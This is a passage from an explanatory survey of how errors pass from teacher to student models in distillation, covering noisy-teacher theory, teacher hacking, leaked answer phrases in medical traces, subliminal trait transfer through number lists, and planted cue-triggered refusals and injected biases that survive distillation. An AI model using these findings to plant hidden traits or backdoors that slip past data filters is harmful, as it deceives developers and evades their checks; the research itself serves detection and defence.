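Suppose a teacher writes "3,000 litres" 80% of the time and "300 litres" 20% of the time. Its policy could always be right, with noise changing the answer to "300" in 20% of cases. Or the policy itself could give "300" one time in nine, with noise changing the answer to "300" in only 10% of cases, since the teacher would still write "3,000" with probability 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. The outputs are identical, as in the two worlds of the previous section, and querying the teacher in different states doesn't distinguish the two cases.

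NAILGUN works without knowing the noise because its assumptions make it possible to tell the clean policy from the noise. The clean policy must be deterministic. The noise rate can be at most α, the noise can put a probability of at most ρ on any single token, and α(1 + ρ) must be below 1. The last condition can be rearranged as 1 − α > αρ, which means that in every state the right token is more likely than any particular wrong one. A majority vote works under the same condition, which here must hold at every step of the task.

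The theorems apply to unstable errors. A teacher that always writes "3 cubic metres is 300 litres" violates their condition, and its student learns the wrong conversion whether it trains on a fixed set of trajectories or fresh ones.

### Two experiments with very noisy teachers

Sriraman and colleagues tested these ideas by having small models add up 31 digits modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7) and write down each running total. The clean teacher was essentially perfect. To make it noisy, they replaced each token with a random digit with probability 0.2 and made every digit after the first wrong total random. Only about 0.3% of the noisy teacher's traces are entirely correct, and on average a trace contains just under five correct totals before its first error.

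The experiments compared three kinds of training, on up to 3 million problems each. Offline imitation trained the student on the noisy teacher's stored traces. In standard on-policy distillation, the student wrote the traces by sampling from its own probabilities. The practical version of NAIL was almost the same, but the student wrote greedily, always choosing its most likely token. Both on-policy methods had forward-KL and reverse-KL versions.

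With the noisy teacher, both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while offline imitation and both versions of standard on-policy distillation failed completely. Training on the student's own states was therefore not enough. A student that samples its tokens soon writes a wrong total by chance, and from then on this teacher's guidance is random. Greedy decoding avoids those chance errors. A little randomness in the student's token choices did no harm, but a lot hurt both versions of NAIL.

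The rule that advice becomes random after an error affected the results even when the noise rate was zero. Offline imitation learned fastest in that setting, as the theory for clean teachers predicts. Forward-KL on-policy distillation stayed near chance, even though its teacher made no mistakes of its own, because the student's sampled errors kept making the teacher's advice random. Standard on-policy distillation's poor performance in this task is therefore partly due to that rule.

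Sriraman and colleagues also varied the number of digits from 3 to 31 and the noise rate from 0 to 0.2. As expected, offline imitation got worse once the traces were long and noisy enough for most of them to go wrong. But in some intermediate settings, a small amount of noise made offline students learn faster. They suggest that a few errors expose the student to states slightly off the correct path, which makes it more robust. Noise therefore doesn't always harm the student, at least while most traces are still correct.

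The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, with a Gemma 3 model of 1 billion parameters as the teacher and one of 270 million as the student. The noise came from raising the teacher's sampling temperature, which flattens its probabilities. The teacher solved 59.89% of the test problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4, where its output often degenerated into random characters.

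Students that imitated the temperature-4 teacher offline ended up at 0%, below the 9.09% they had scored before training. Both versions of standard on-policy distillation also stayed at 0%. NAIL did better, but the paper is inconsistent about which versions succeeded. According to the main text, only the reverse-KL version did, while according to the appendix, both versions rose above 9.09%.

At temperature 1, every on-policy method clearly beat offline imitation, and the two forward-KL versions reached about 40%. Sriraman and colleagues call this teacher clean and attribute the gap to the student being too small to match it. But the teacher solved only 54% of the training problems at that temperature, so nearly half of the traces in the offline data ended in a wrong answer. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of a small student and a faulty teacher.

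### How artificial is the noise?

The teacher's errors in both tasks are quite artificial, since nobody would distil from a model at temperature 4 when the same model is available at temperature 1. Raising the temperature also doesn't change how the tokens rank by probability, so the errors are unstable by construction, which is the case NAIL is built for. We can therefore learn little from raising the temperature about a teacher whose most likely token is wrong.

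The unrealistic part of the addition task is that the damage is permanent. A reasoning model sometimes notices a mistake and goes back, like the coding agent described earlier that undid its own bad patch. Once the mistake is repaired, the trace returns to states where the teacher's behaviour is worth copying. The exponential loss depends on the trace never returning to such states.

The model also gives every step the same independent chance of noise, while real errors probably cluster in hard problems. Suppose a teacher averages ten errors per 1,000-step trace, the bad case in the table, but all the errors fall in half of its traces. The other half is then clean, so getting a given number of clean traces takes only twice as many traces overall. But the clean half will consist of the easy problems. If the hard problems form a separate category, the student may see no clean trace for that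 category, and more data of the same kind won't supply one.

Sriraman and colleagues acknowledge that their noise is idealised and their experiments small. I trust the mechanism more than the numbers. The corridor shows the mechanism plainly, but neither experiment shows how often real tasks resemble corridors.

### Seeing the same mistake fifty times

The harm from reusing stored trajectories does not depend on their length. Take again the teacher that answers the tank problem with 100 minutes four times in five and with 60 minutes otherwise. If the one stored answer is 60, fifty passes over the data show the student "60 minutes" fifty times, whereas fifty fresh samples would show it about forty correct answers and ten wrong ones. Repeated passes add no new evidence about what the teacher usually says, so an unstable error in a fixed set behaves, for that problem, like a systematic one.

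Offline on-policy distillation has the same weakness. Ai and colleagues point out that the reuse that makes it efficient also makes imperfect supervision persist. For example, in *SWE-OPD* (2026), a recent method for training coding agents, the saved trajectories and the teacher's scores stay fixed and only the student changes.

### Teacher hacking

The most direct experiment on reuse is by Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*. They define teacher hacking as a student getting closer to its teacher while getting further from the truth. The name comes from reward hacking, in which a model trained to maximize an imperfect score learns to produce bad outputs that score well.

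Detecting this requires measuring distance from the truth, which is hard for tasks like summarising. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore treated one model as the truth. This *oracle* was Flan-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters. The teachers and students were smaller T5 models, with 77 million, 250 million or 800 million parameters.

For the main experiment, on summarising news articles, the procedure was:

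1. The oracle wrote summaries for 25,000 prompts, and both the teacher (800 million parameters) and the student (250 million) trained on them. This gave the teacher a good but imperfect approximation of the oracle.
2. The teacher wrote one response to each of 200,000 further prompts.
3. The student trained on these responses for 50 epochs, meaning 50 passes through the data, and matched the teacher's full probabilities at every token.
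4. On prompts held out of training, the researchers tracked how far the student was from the teacher and how far it was from the oracle.

The student's distance to the teacher kept falling, but its distance to the oracle fell at first and then rose, so a plot of one against the other is U-shaped. An ordinary developer, who could measure only the distance to the teacher, would still see improvement after the student had started getting worse by the measure that matters, its distance to the oracle.

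It may seem odd that both can happen at once when the teacher itself is fairly close to the truth. An invented example shows how. Suppose a summary can open with one of three words:

| | "Police" | "Officers" | "Detectives" | KL from teacher | KL from oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | 0 |
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Student, early | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.069 | 0.038 |
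| Student, late | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.027 | 0.120 |

The teacher overuses "Officers". The late student is closer to the teacher than the early one was, but it exaggerates this overuse and is now three times as far from the oracle. Tiapkin and colleagues measured only the distances, so we don't know whether the T5 students went wrong in this way.

The effect disappeared when the teacher wrote new responses for every batch, and both distances kept falling. The same happened when the current student wrote them. Since the teacher was just as imperfect as before and still wrote the responses in the first case, the harm must have come from training repeatedly on a fixed set. The stored targets were full probability distributions, so they contained no sampling error, but the fixed set lacked variety in the states at which the student saw them.

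Fresh data only keeps the student from ending up worse than its teacher. The student's distance from the oracle still approaches the teacher's, which is 0.038 in the table.

The effect appeared only after the first one to three epochs, during which the distance to the oracle stayed stable. Many developers train for no longer than that. The effect also appeared in translation and instruction-following, and with reverse KL in place of forward KL.

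### How it differs from overfitting, and how to spot it

In ordinary overfitting, a student memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. A developer can detect this when the student's distance from the teacher on held-out prompts starts to rise. This check doesn't detect teacher hacking, because the distance keeps falling as the student learns to imitate the teacher on prompts it has never seen.

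Teacher hacking and overfitting were harder to tell apart in the experiments than in the definitions. When the largest teacher trained the smallest student, the student's distance from the teacher on held-out data rose slightly, and Tiapkin and colleagues classed this as overfitting. When the middle-sized teacher trained the smallest student, that distance levelled off, and they classed this as teacher hacking, although their definition requires the distance to fall. In both cases the student moved away from the oracle. Some of what they call teacher hacking may be early overfitting.

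They also propose a warning sign that needs no oracle. With fresh data, the held-out distance to the teacher followed a power law,

distance = c × t^(−a)

where t is the training time and a and c are constants. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, which means that every doubling of the training time cuts the distance by the same percentage (19% if a = 0.3). With fixed data, the curve followed the line at first and then bent away from it, and the bend coincided with the point where the distance to the oracle began to rise. A developer who sees the gains per doubling shrink from 19% to 5% thus has a reason to stop or to get new data.

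I doubt that this is a dependable detector. Overfitting would also bend the curve, though that matters little because the response would be the same. The paper's test of prompt variety shows a more serious problem. Tiapkin and colleagues kept the number of responses constant but used only a half or a fifth of the prompts, with two or five responses to each. The training loss and the distance to the teacher barely changed, but the distance to the oracle got clearly worse. A developer watching only the distance to the teacher would have missed that difference. The bend also can't reveal a systematic error, because a student that copies one steadily stays on the straight line.

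### What reduced the damage

The same test suggests that a developer with a fixed number of responses should spread them over as many different prompts as possible. Doing so helped with summaries and instruction-following but made almost no difference in translation, perhaps because the sentences were short and similar.

If no more prompts are available, adding responses to the existing ones helps. Using two or three responses per prompt instead of one brought the student closer to both the teacher and the oracle. The length of training stayed the same, so the student trained on each stored response only half or a third as often, which should help if repetition is the cause.

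Mixing in some fresh data also worked. When the current student wrote the responses for 10% of the batches, its distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and at 50% the problem disappeared. Over 50 epochs of 200,000 prompts, even 10% comes to a million new responses, five times the size of the stored set, and the teacher has to process them all.

Training on responses written by the student has its own risk, because the student can learn to write degenerate text that the teacher scores highly. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) and *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) both describe this. In *Mismatch Matters*, the share of repetitive outputs rose from 16.8% to 48% during training.

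### Does this hold for larger models?

The T5 models are tiny and old by current standards, and the most similar later experiments on larger models don't use an oracle. One of them produced a clearly opposite result. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on long reasoning traces, mostly written by other models. They fixed the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied the number of distinct traces, from one pass over 51,200 traces to many passes over a few hundred.

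Training repeatedly on a small set of traces worked better than a single pass over a larger set. Olmo3-7B averaged 39% on three hard mathematics and science benchmarks after 32 passes over 1,600 traces, compared with 17% after one pass over 51,200 traces. The advantage persisted when the teacher had only 0.6 billion parameters, and even when all the traces ended in wrong answers.

Meanwhile, the loss on held-out traces rose substantially. The students got worse at predicting their teachers' text as they got better at solving problems, which is nearly the reverse of teacher hacking.

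Much of the gain seems to come from the student finishing more of its answers, rather than from better reasoning. Unfinished answers score nothing, and the student finished 24% of its answers within the length limit after one pass and 89% after 32 passes. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition mainly brings out abilities the model already had from earlier training. If so, the student did not rely on the stored traces for its knowledge of mathematics, and errors in them would do less harm than in a task it had to learn from the teacher.

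The two experiments also differ in what they varied and what they measured. Tiapkin and colleagues trained for longer on the same data and measured how closely the student's whole distribution matched the oracle's. Kopiczko and colleagues used less data with the same amount of training and counted correct final answers. A student can drift far from the ideal distribution of texts and still get the final answer right.

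Teacher hacking is therefore well supported for small models that learn a style of output from the teacher, but untested for large models that learn to reason. Stopping the large models after one to three epochs would have given worse results in every setting that Kopiczko and colleagues tried. But more training on the smallest teacher's traces still harmed its student. When the number of updates and the number of different traces both quadrupled, the best share of problems that this student solved in at least one of several attempts fell from 54.0% to 49.5%. Under the same change, the student of an 8-billion-parameter teacher rose from 55.0% to 66.6%.

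## Which teacher errors have been found in students?

Researchers deliberately created most of the faulty teachers described so far, for example by adding random digits or multiplying answers by 1.25. Students also pick up unintended mistakes. Some of these are visible in the stored data, while others reach the student through data that looks harmless.

### A phrase that only the teacher could use

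A teacher can normally pass on only what it knows. To get around this, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, gave their teacher, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, each patient's case history and the correct diagnosis. The teacher wrote reasoning that connected the two. They then trained a student with 1.5 billion parameters on 18,388 of these traces, with only the case histories as input.

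The teacher's reasoning referred openly to the answer. For an 18-year-old with mild facial weakness and easily tired legs, it listed the signs of nemaline myopathy, a muscle disease, and added: "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". ("Ground truth" is machine-learning jargon for the correct answer.) Such sentences were true in the training data, because the teacher had the diagnosis in front of it. The student learned to write them without having the diagnosis. On 2,000 test cases:

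- The student wrote a "ground truth is" phrase in 678 cases (33.9%).
- In 604 of those (89.1%), the phrase named the wrong disease.
- In about 450 of those (74.5%), the student gave that wrong disease as its final answer.

In the stored traces, a case history is often followed by the phrase and then the name of a disease. A student that can't work out the disease therefore still lowers its training loss by writing the phrase and guessing a name.

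The teacher never wrote the phrase when it worked on the test cases without the diagnosis, so testing it beforehand wouldn't have revealed the error. Checking the final answers in the training data wouldn't have helped much either, since a teacher that already has the diagnosis can be expected to give it as its answer.

Singh and colleagues then deleted these phrases from the traces and trained a second student in the same way. It wrote the phrase in only 3 of the 2,000 cases. The table gives each model's accuracy, with the cases grouped by what the *first* student wrote:

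| | All 2,000 cases | No phrase (1,322) | Phrase with right disease (74) | Phrase with wrong disease (604) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, without the diagnosis | 0.155 | 0.179 | 0.297 | 0.096 |
| Student, original traces | 0.172 | 0.205 | 0.770 | 0.026 |
| Student, phrases deleted | 0.196 | 0.219 | 0.500 | 0.106 |

The first student's lead over the teacher could be due to chance (p = 0.129), but the second student's lead is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

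Singh and colleagues describe a collapse of 18 percentage points, from 0.205 without the phrase to 0.026 when it names the wrong disease. Much of that gap is because the 604 cases are harder. The teacher and the second student also scored only about 0.10 on them, so the phrase probably lowered the first student's score on these cases by 8 points or fewer.

Deleting the phrases also seems to have made some results worse. Compared with the first student, the second got about 48 more cases right in the last column and 19 more in the "no phrase" column, but about 20 fewer where the first student had named the right disease. These subtotals are unreliable because the cases were grouped by the first student's results, which makes that student look too good in the groups where it succeeded and too bad in those where it failed. This bias doesn't affect the overall gain of 0.024.

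The deletion has other limits. It used a search pattern that matches one family of phrases, so it would miss a sentence that revealed the diagnosis in other words. It also kept all the reasoning that the teacher had built around an answer it already had. The second student expressed doubt only about half as often as the teacher, which is worrying in a model that is wrong four times out of five.

The gain was mostly in the more common diseases. For the quarter of diseases with the fewest training cases, typically seven each, the teacher scored slightly higher than the second student (0.148 against 0.133). None of these models is useful for diagnosis. A simple keyword search that returned the diagnosis of the most similar training case was right 39% of the time.

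### Copied and invented translations

Distillation for machine translation allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can train the same small model on either a larger model's translations or the original ones. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained both versions for five translation directions between European languages. The distilled students scored higher on the usual quality measures than baselines trained on the original data, and the teachers scored higher than both. The students' faults appeared only in more specific tests.

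One test measured *extractive memorisation*, in which a model produces a complete training translation after reading at most three-quarters of the source. For example, one student was given a Polish phrase about the Trinidad and Tobago team that stopped before the word for football, and it still wrote "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". Of the original translations that each model reproduced exactly, students could complete a 57% larger share in this way than baselines could. This is surprising because the students had seen only 18.4% of the original translations, the ones that the teachers had reproduced word for word.

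Students also memorised text that their teachers had written. One source phrase ended in a web address, AmarillasLatinas.net, and the teacher's translation correctly included it. When the researchers removed the address from the source, the student still added it to the translation, but the teacher did not. Such cases made up 59% of the students' extractively memorised examples.

Dankers and Raunak also counted two kinds of hallucination, or output with no basis in the source. In one kind, a model gives the same translation for five or more different source sentences. Teachers did this most often and baselines least, with students 13.8% above the baselines, as would be expected if students inherited the error from their teachers.

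At other times a model gets stuck in a loop, repeating a phrase such as the German "in der Regel in der Regel in der Regel". Students did this 31% more often than baselines on average, though the figure varied widely and there was no increase from Polish to English. The teachers looped less than both the students and the baselines, so the students can't simply have copied the loops. But the teacher's text still affected how often students looped. When the researchers briefly fine-tuned the teachers on examples they already handled well, loops fell by 55% in the teachers and by 59% in students trained on their new translations.

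Some faults did not pass to the students. On badly matched sentence pairs in the original data, the students' translations had higher automatic quality scores than those of both the teachers and the baselines. Students also rarely reproduced the original translation of a sentence when the teacher's output for it had very low confidence. This fits the earlier distinction between systematic and unstable errors, because low-confidence translations are less likely to follow a pattern that recurs elsewhere in the data.

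### Biases and their corrections

A student can also become biased by imitating a biased teacher on data that would otherwise have made it fair. Ojha, Li and colleagues showed this in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2023), using networks that classify the gender of a face. They chose one set of photographs so that a student trained on it alone was about equally accurate for seven racial groups. They trained the teacher on another set, chosen to make it more accurate overall but relatively poor on one group. When the student learned from the fair set while matching the teacher's probabilities on it, its overall accuracy rose, but it improved less on the teacher's weak group. Its accuracy therefore became less equal across groups, though not necessarily lower for any of them.

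Developers can try to correct a teacher's bias before distilling from it. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested whether such corrections carry over to students. The biases they studied were shortcuts, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them, which fails when a water bird is photographed on land. They applied eight correction methods to language and image models, distilled the corrected models into students of various sizes, and compared accuracy on ordinary tests with accuracy on tests where the shortcut fails.

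The correction often weakened in students, which generally did worse than their teachers on both kinds of test. The smallest students tended to lose more of the protection against shortcuts. Students kept the correction best when they were similar in size to their teachers. A larger teacher didn't reliably help. With uncorrected models, replacing a tiny student's medium teacher with a larger one widened the gap between the two tests from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

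Cheng and colleagues also trained students of the same size with the same corrections but without a teacher, and conclude that these students are less biased than the distilled ones. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because the two kinds of student scored about the same on the tests where shortcuts fail. The distilled students had a wider gap between those tests and the ordinary ones because they did better on the ordinary ones, so a developer might reasonably prefer them. The models were also older and smaller than today's chat models.

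Compression can change a model's fairness and social biases in ways that standard performance scores don't show, according to *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026).

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A reader could have spotted the phrase in the rare-disease traces, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that students can also inherit traits that reading the data does not reveal. They named this *subliminal learning*. In the example described in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, the researchers fine-tuned a teacher to like owls and had it continue lists of whole numbers. A student trained on those lists then named the owl as its favourite animal.

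Later researchers have repeated the experiment many times, usually like this:

1. They take a language model and give one copy a trait, often through a system prompt (a standing instruction) such as "You love cats". This copy is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short number sequences.
3. A filter discards every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A fresh copy of the original model, the student, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining responses, without the system prompt.
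5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

Harmful traits can pass in the same way. Students trained on numbers generated by a teacher that gave malicious answers became more likely to give unethical or dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that the filtering may have missed some meaningful references. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at picking out the ones linked to a trait. Other evidence also counts against Hickok's explanation. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within the responses destroys the effect, even though it would leave telltale numbers like 666 intact. The effect also mostly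 disappears when the student starts from a different model, even one that should be able to understand the same references.

### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. Its core fits in a few lines if the student imitates the teacher's outputs with a squared-error loss. Let θ₀ be the starting weights that teacher and student share. Suppose the teacher then takes one small training step v that lowers some loss L, such as a loss that is low when the model names owls:

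v = −η∇L(θ₀)

where η is a small positive number. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on number prompts change when its weights change. The teacher's number outputs then differ from the student's by about Jv. One small imitation step moves the student's weights by cJᵀJv, where c is another small positive number. This changes the owl loss by about

∇L(θ₀) · cJᵀJv = −(c/η) ‖Jv‖² ≤ 0

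The student's owl loss therefore cannot rise, and it falls unless the teacher's step left its number outputs unchanged. This holds even if the number prompts have nothing to do with owls, but it requires the two models to share θ₀. If the student started elsewhere, its J and ∇L would be different, and the last line would no longer have to be negative.

The theorem covers only very small steps and gives the direction of the change, not its size. Actual students take many steps and usually train on sampled tokens, so experiments have to show how large the effect is.

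### What the student seems to learn

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more concrete mechanism. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the average difference between a model's activations with and without a prompt such as "You love cats". This difference is called a *steering vector*. Adding it to the model's activations when the prompt is absent often makes the model behave as if it had received the prompt.

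On this account, the prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector. The vector makes the teacher favour cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student trained to predict those numbers learns a similar vector, so it comes to favour cats too. The effect on numbers is specific to the model, which would explain why a different model doesn't pick up the trait.

Several of their tests support this. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the trait. Cancelling the learned vector in a trained student removed more than half of the behaviour. They also tried to induce a preference for each of 16 animals by steering. This failed for four of them, including raccoons and frogs, and students did not learn to like those four from numbers either. But the vector doesn't explain everything, because some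 of the preference remained after they cancelled it.

The signal in the numbers is weak. Demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). The trait can also change as it passes to the student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to name traits related to the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that the student of a teacher that loves owls may have learned only the concept of owls and not the liking for them. Earlier experiments could not distinguish between these outcomes.

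### How robust is the effect?

Most of the experiments on open models use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. The *rank* of the correction limits how complex it can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is strongest at intermediate ranks and disappears when all the weights are trained. Blank and colleagues also saw no effect under full fine-tuning in three models, but they interpret low rank as part of the mechanism, not as an artefact. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, but these results make the dispute hard to settle because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

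The effect also depends on the system prompt at test time. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, students trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of their answers when the system prompt was the same as in training. With an empty system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

A low figure like this does not prove that the trait is gone. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed an owl preference through ten generations of students. Each student was a fresh copy of the same model, trained only on numbers from the generation before. Owls appeared in 55.6% of answers in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, compared with none of 300 answers from the original model. With an empty system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its activations were still shifted toward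 those of the original teachers. When the researchers added the tenth generation's shift to the original model, that model mentioned owls even with the empty prompt.

Vo and colleagues included a control chain whose first model had no owl training, and adding that chain's shift to the original model produced no owls. However, they chose two of their three main chains because those teachers produced plenty of usable data, so other teachers may pass on less of the trait. The trait disappeared in a chain whose teacher produced very little usable data.

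Several current pipelines meet the requirement for a shared starting model, since they distil from specialist teachers into another copy of the same base model. The requirement also may not always hold, as Vo and colleagues cite work in which ordinary text, unlike numbers, carried a trait between different architectures. However, the experiments on open models mostly concern harmless preferences in models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Evidence that a broad tendency, such as a preference for owls, can pass through unrelated data doesn't establish that a narrow mistake can, such as a wrong unit conversion that matters only for certain questions.

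### Planted behaviours

To learn which properties survive distillation, some researchers deliberately plant them in a teacher, so they know what to look for in the student. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared two such properties. Some of the teachers had trained on science questions from standard benchmarks, which raises their benchmark scores. Others had a planted habit of refusing requests only when the prompt contained a particular cue.

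Students of the benchmark-trained teachers generally improved on a graduate-level science test, even when they had trained only on number sequences. Teachers that refused in response to a cue did so nearly every time it appeared, but students trained on their text refused no more often than before distillation. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text did inherit the habit to varying degrees, and in the strongest case they refused most of the time.

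Mansurov and colleagues suggest that whether a student picks up a property of its teacher depends on how much of the teacher's behaviour that property affects. Benchmark training slightly changes almost all of the teacher's outputs, so even unrelated text contains some sign of it. A refusal that depends on a cue doesn't affect text written without the cue. The teacher's full probabilities contain much more information than the text. In Hinton and colleagues' experiment, for example, the small probabilities were enough for a student to learn about a digit it had never seen.

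Training a student on the teacher's probabilities helps to average out unstable errors, but it can also pass on hidden behaviour that training on the text alone would not.

Distillation can strengthen a planted behaviour. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), a planted bias appeared more often in the student's responses than in the teacher's. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited or Learned?* that distillation can also change what triggers a planted refusal. Some students refused in a narrower range of situations than their teachers, and others refused more indiscriminately. Testing only the teacher is therefore a poor way to predict how its student will behave.

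### When is an error inherited?

Teachers and students often make the same mistakes for reasons unrelated to distillation. Both may have been trained on the same misleading web pages, or the question may be hard. To call an error inherited, a researcher needs to know what the student would have done without this particular teacher, which takes at least two comparisons.

The first comparison is with an undistilled baseline, either the student before distillation or, better, a model of the same size trained on the same prompts without the teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained such models and unexpectedly found that, in two of the three model families, students with no teacher could learn the planted behaviour almost as well as distilled students did, because the distillation data itself contained some examples of it. When the data contained no such examples, the students did not acquire the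 behaviour. Without this comparison, the teacher would have seemed responsible for behaviour that came mainly from the data.

The other comparison is with the student of a clean teacher, one that lacks the error but is otherwise the same. It shows what distillation does by itself. Mansurov and colleagues ran this control for their smallest student, which has 0.6 billion parameters. These are its scores after training on number sequences:

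| Benchmark | Before distillation | After a clean teacher | After a benchmark-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.3% | 28.3% | 29.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 50.0% | 47.4% | 56.3% |

On GPQA, the student's score rose by 3.5 points, but it also rose by 2 points with the clean teacher. The remaining 1.5 points are three questions on a 198-question test, which is far too few to be convincing when most of the experiments were run only once. On ARC-Challenge, the student's score rose by 6.3 points, while the clean teacher's numbers lowered it slightly, so the effect of the benchmark training is 8.9 points. This is much better evidence, although the two students from another model family barely changed on ARC-Challenge after training on numbers.

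Ojha and colleagues used a similar control for mistakes. They altered photographs to make an image classifier misclassify them, and kept the ones that fooled the teacher. In one set-up, these images fooled an independently trained student 44.2% of the time and students distilled from the teacher between 48% and 52% of the time. To check whether distillation had just made students easier to fool in general, the researchers used another teacher and its students, and made new images designed to fool an unrelated network. These images fooled the distilled and independent students about equally often, so the distilled students had picked up some of their own teacher's particular weaknesses. The effect is modest, and it disappeared when the teacher had a very different architecture from the student.

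By this standard, the rare-disease study gives strong evidence that the phrase came from the teacher and only weak evidence that the wrong diagnoses did. The two students differed only in whether their training traces contained the phrase, and deleting it from the traces almost eliminated it from the student's answers. But Singh and colleagues did not train a student on the correct diagnoses without the teacher's reasoning, so their results don't show whether a wrong diagnosis came from the teacher when the student didn't use the phrase.

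## How closely does the teacher's quality limit the student's?

Students inherit some of their teachers' errors but can still score higher than their teachers. In the rare-disease study, for example, the better student was more accurate than its teacher was when the teacher was not given the diagnosis. A student can outperform its teacher because of what it learned in earlier training, or because it fails to learn some of the teacher's mistakes.

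### Strong students with weak teachers

A student is usually smaller than its teacher. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reversed this, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. For each task they did the following:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. This model was the teacher.
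2. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the best score it could reach.

They then calculated how much of the gap the student had closed:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (best score − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy with correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

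The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, though by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks with yes/no answers, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share was close to zero with the weakest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were similar in size. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

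In many cases, the students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they had clearly copied some mistakes. If a teacher is right on 70% of the questions and its student agrees with it on 80%, they must share a wrong answer on at least 10%. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

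Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a small model's errors are hard for a larger model to learn from limited data. In their early tests with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

They also tried adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term made students slightly worse when they were close to their teachers in size, and no method worked in every setting.

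These students were pretrained on a great deal of human writing, so the labels may have mainly shown them which task to do. Such prior knowledge can protect a student from its teacher's errors, but with unlimited data the student should still learn to copy the teacher perfectly, including its errors.

### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved how much a student must gain in a simpler setting, where the task is to predict a number. Write f for the truth, w for the teacher and s for the student, and let d(a, b) be the average squared difference between two predictors. From all the predictors it can represent, the student picks the one closest to the teacher, which makes d(s, w) as small as possible. The theorem has two main assumptions. The set of predictors must be convex, meaning that any weighted average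 of two predictors in the set is also in the set, and it must contain the truth. Then

d(s, f) ≤ d(w, f) − d(s, w)

The last term is the *misfit*, the distance that remains between student and teacher after training. If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15. A student that can copy the teacher exactly has a misfit of zero, so the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement. It makes the same predictions as the teacher, so its error is also 0.25.

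The proof resembles Pythagoras' theorem. Expanding the square gives

d(w, f) = d(s, w) + d(s, f) + 2 × mean of (w − s)(s − f)

Now move the student a small fraction t of the way from s towards f. Convexity keeps it inside the set, so it cannot get closer to the teacher than s already was. But its distance from the teacher changes by

2t × mean of (w − s)(s − f) + t² d(s, f)

For very small t, the first part dominates, so the mean in it cannot be negative. Dropping that mean from the expansion gives the bound.

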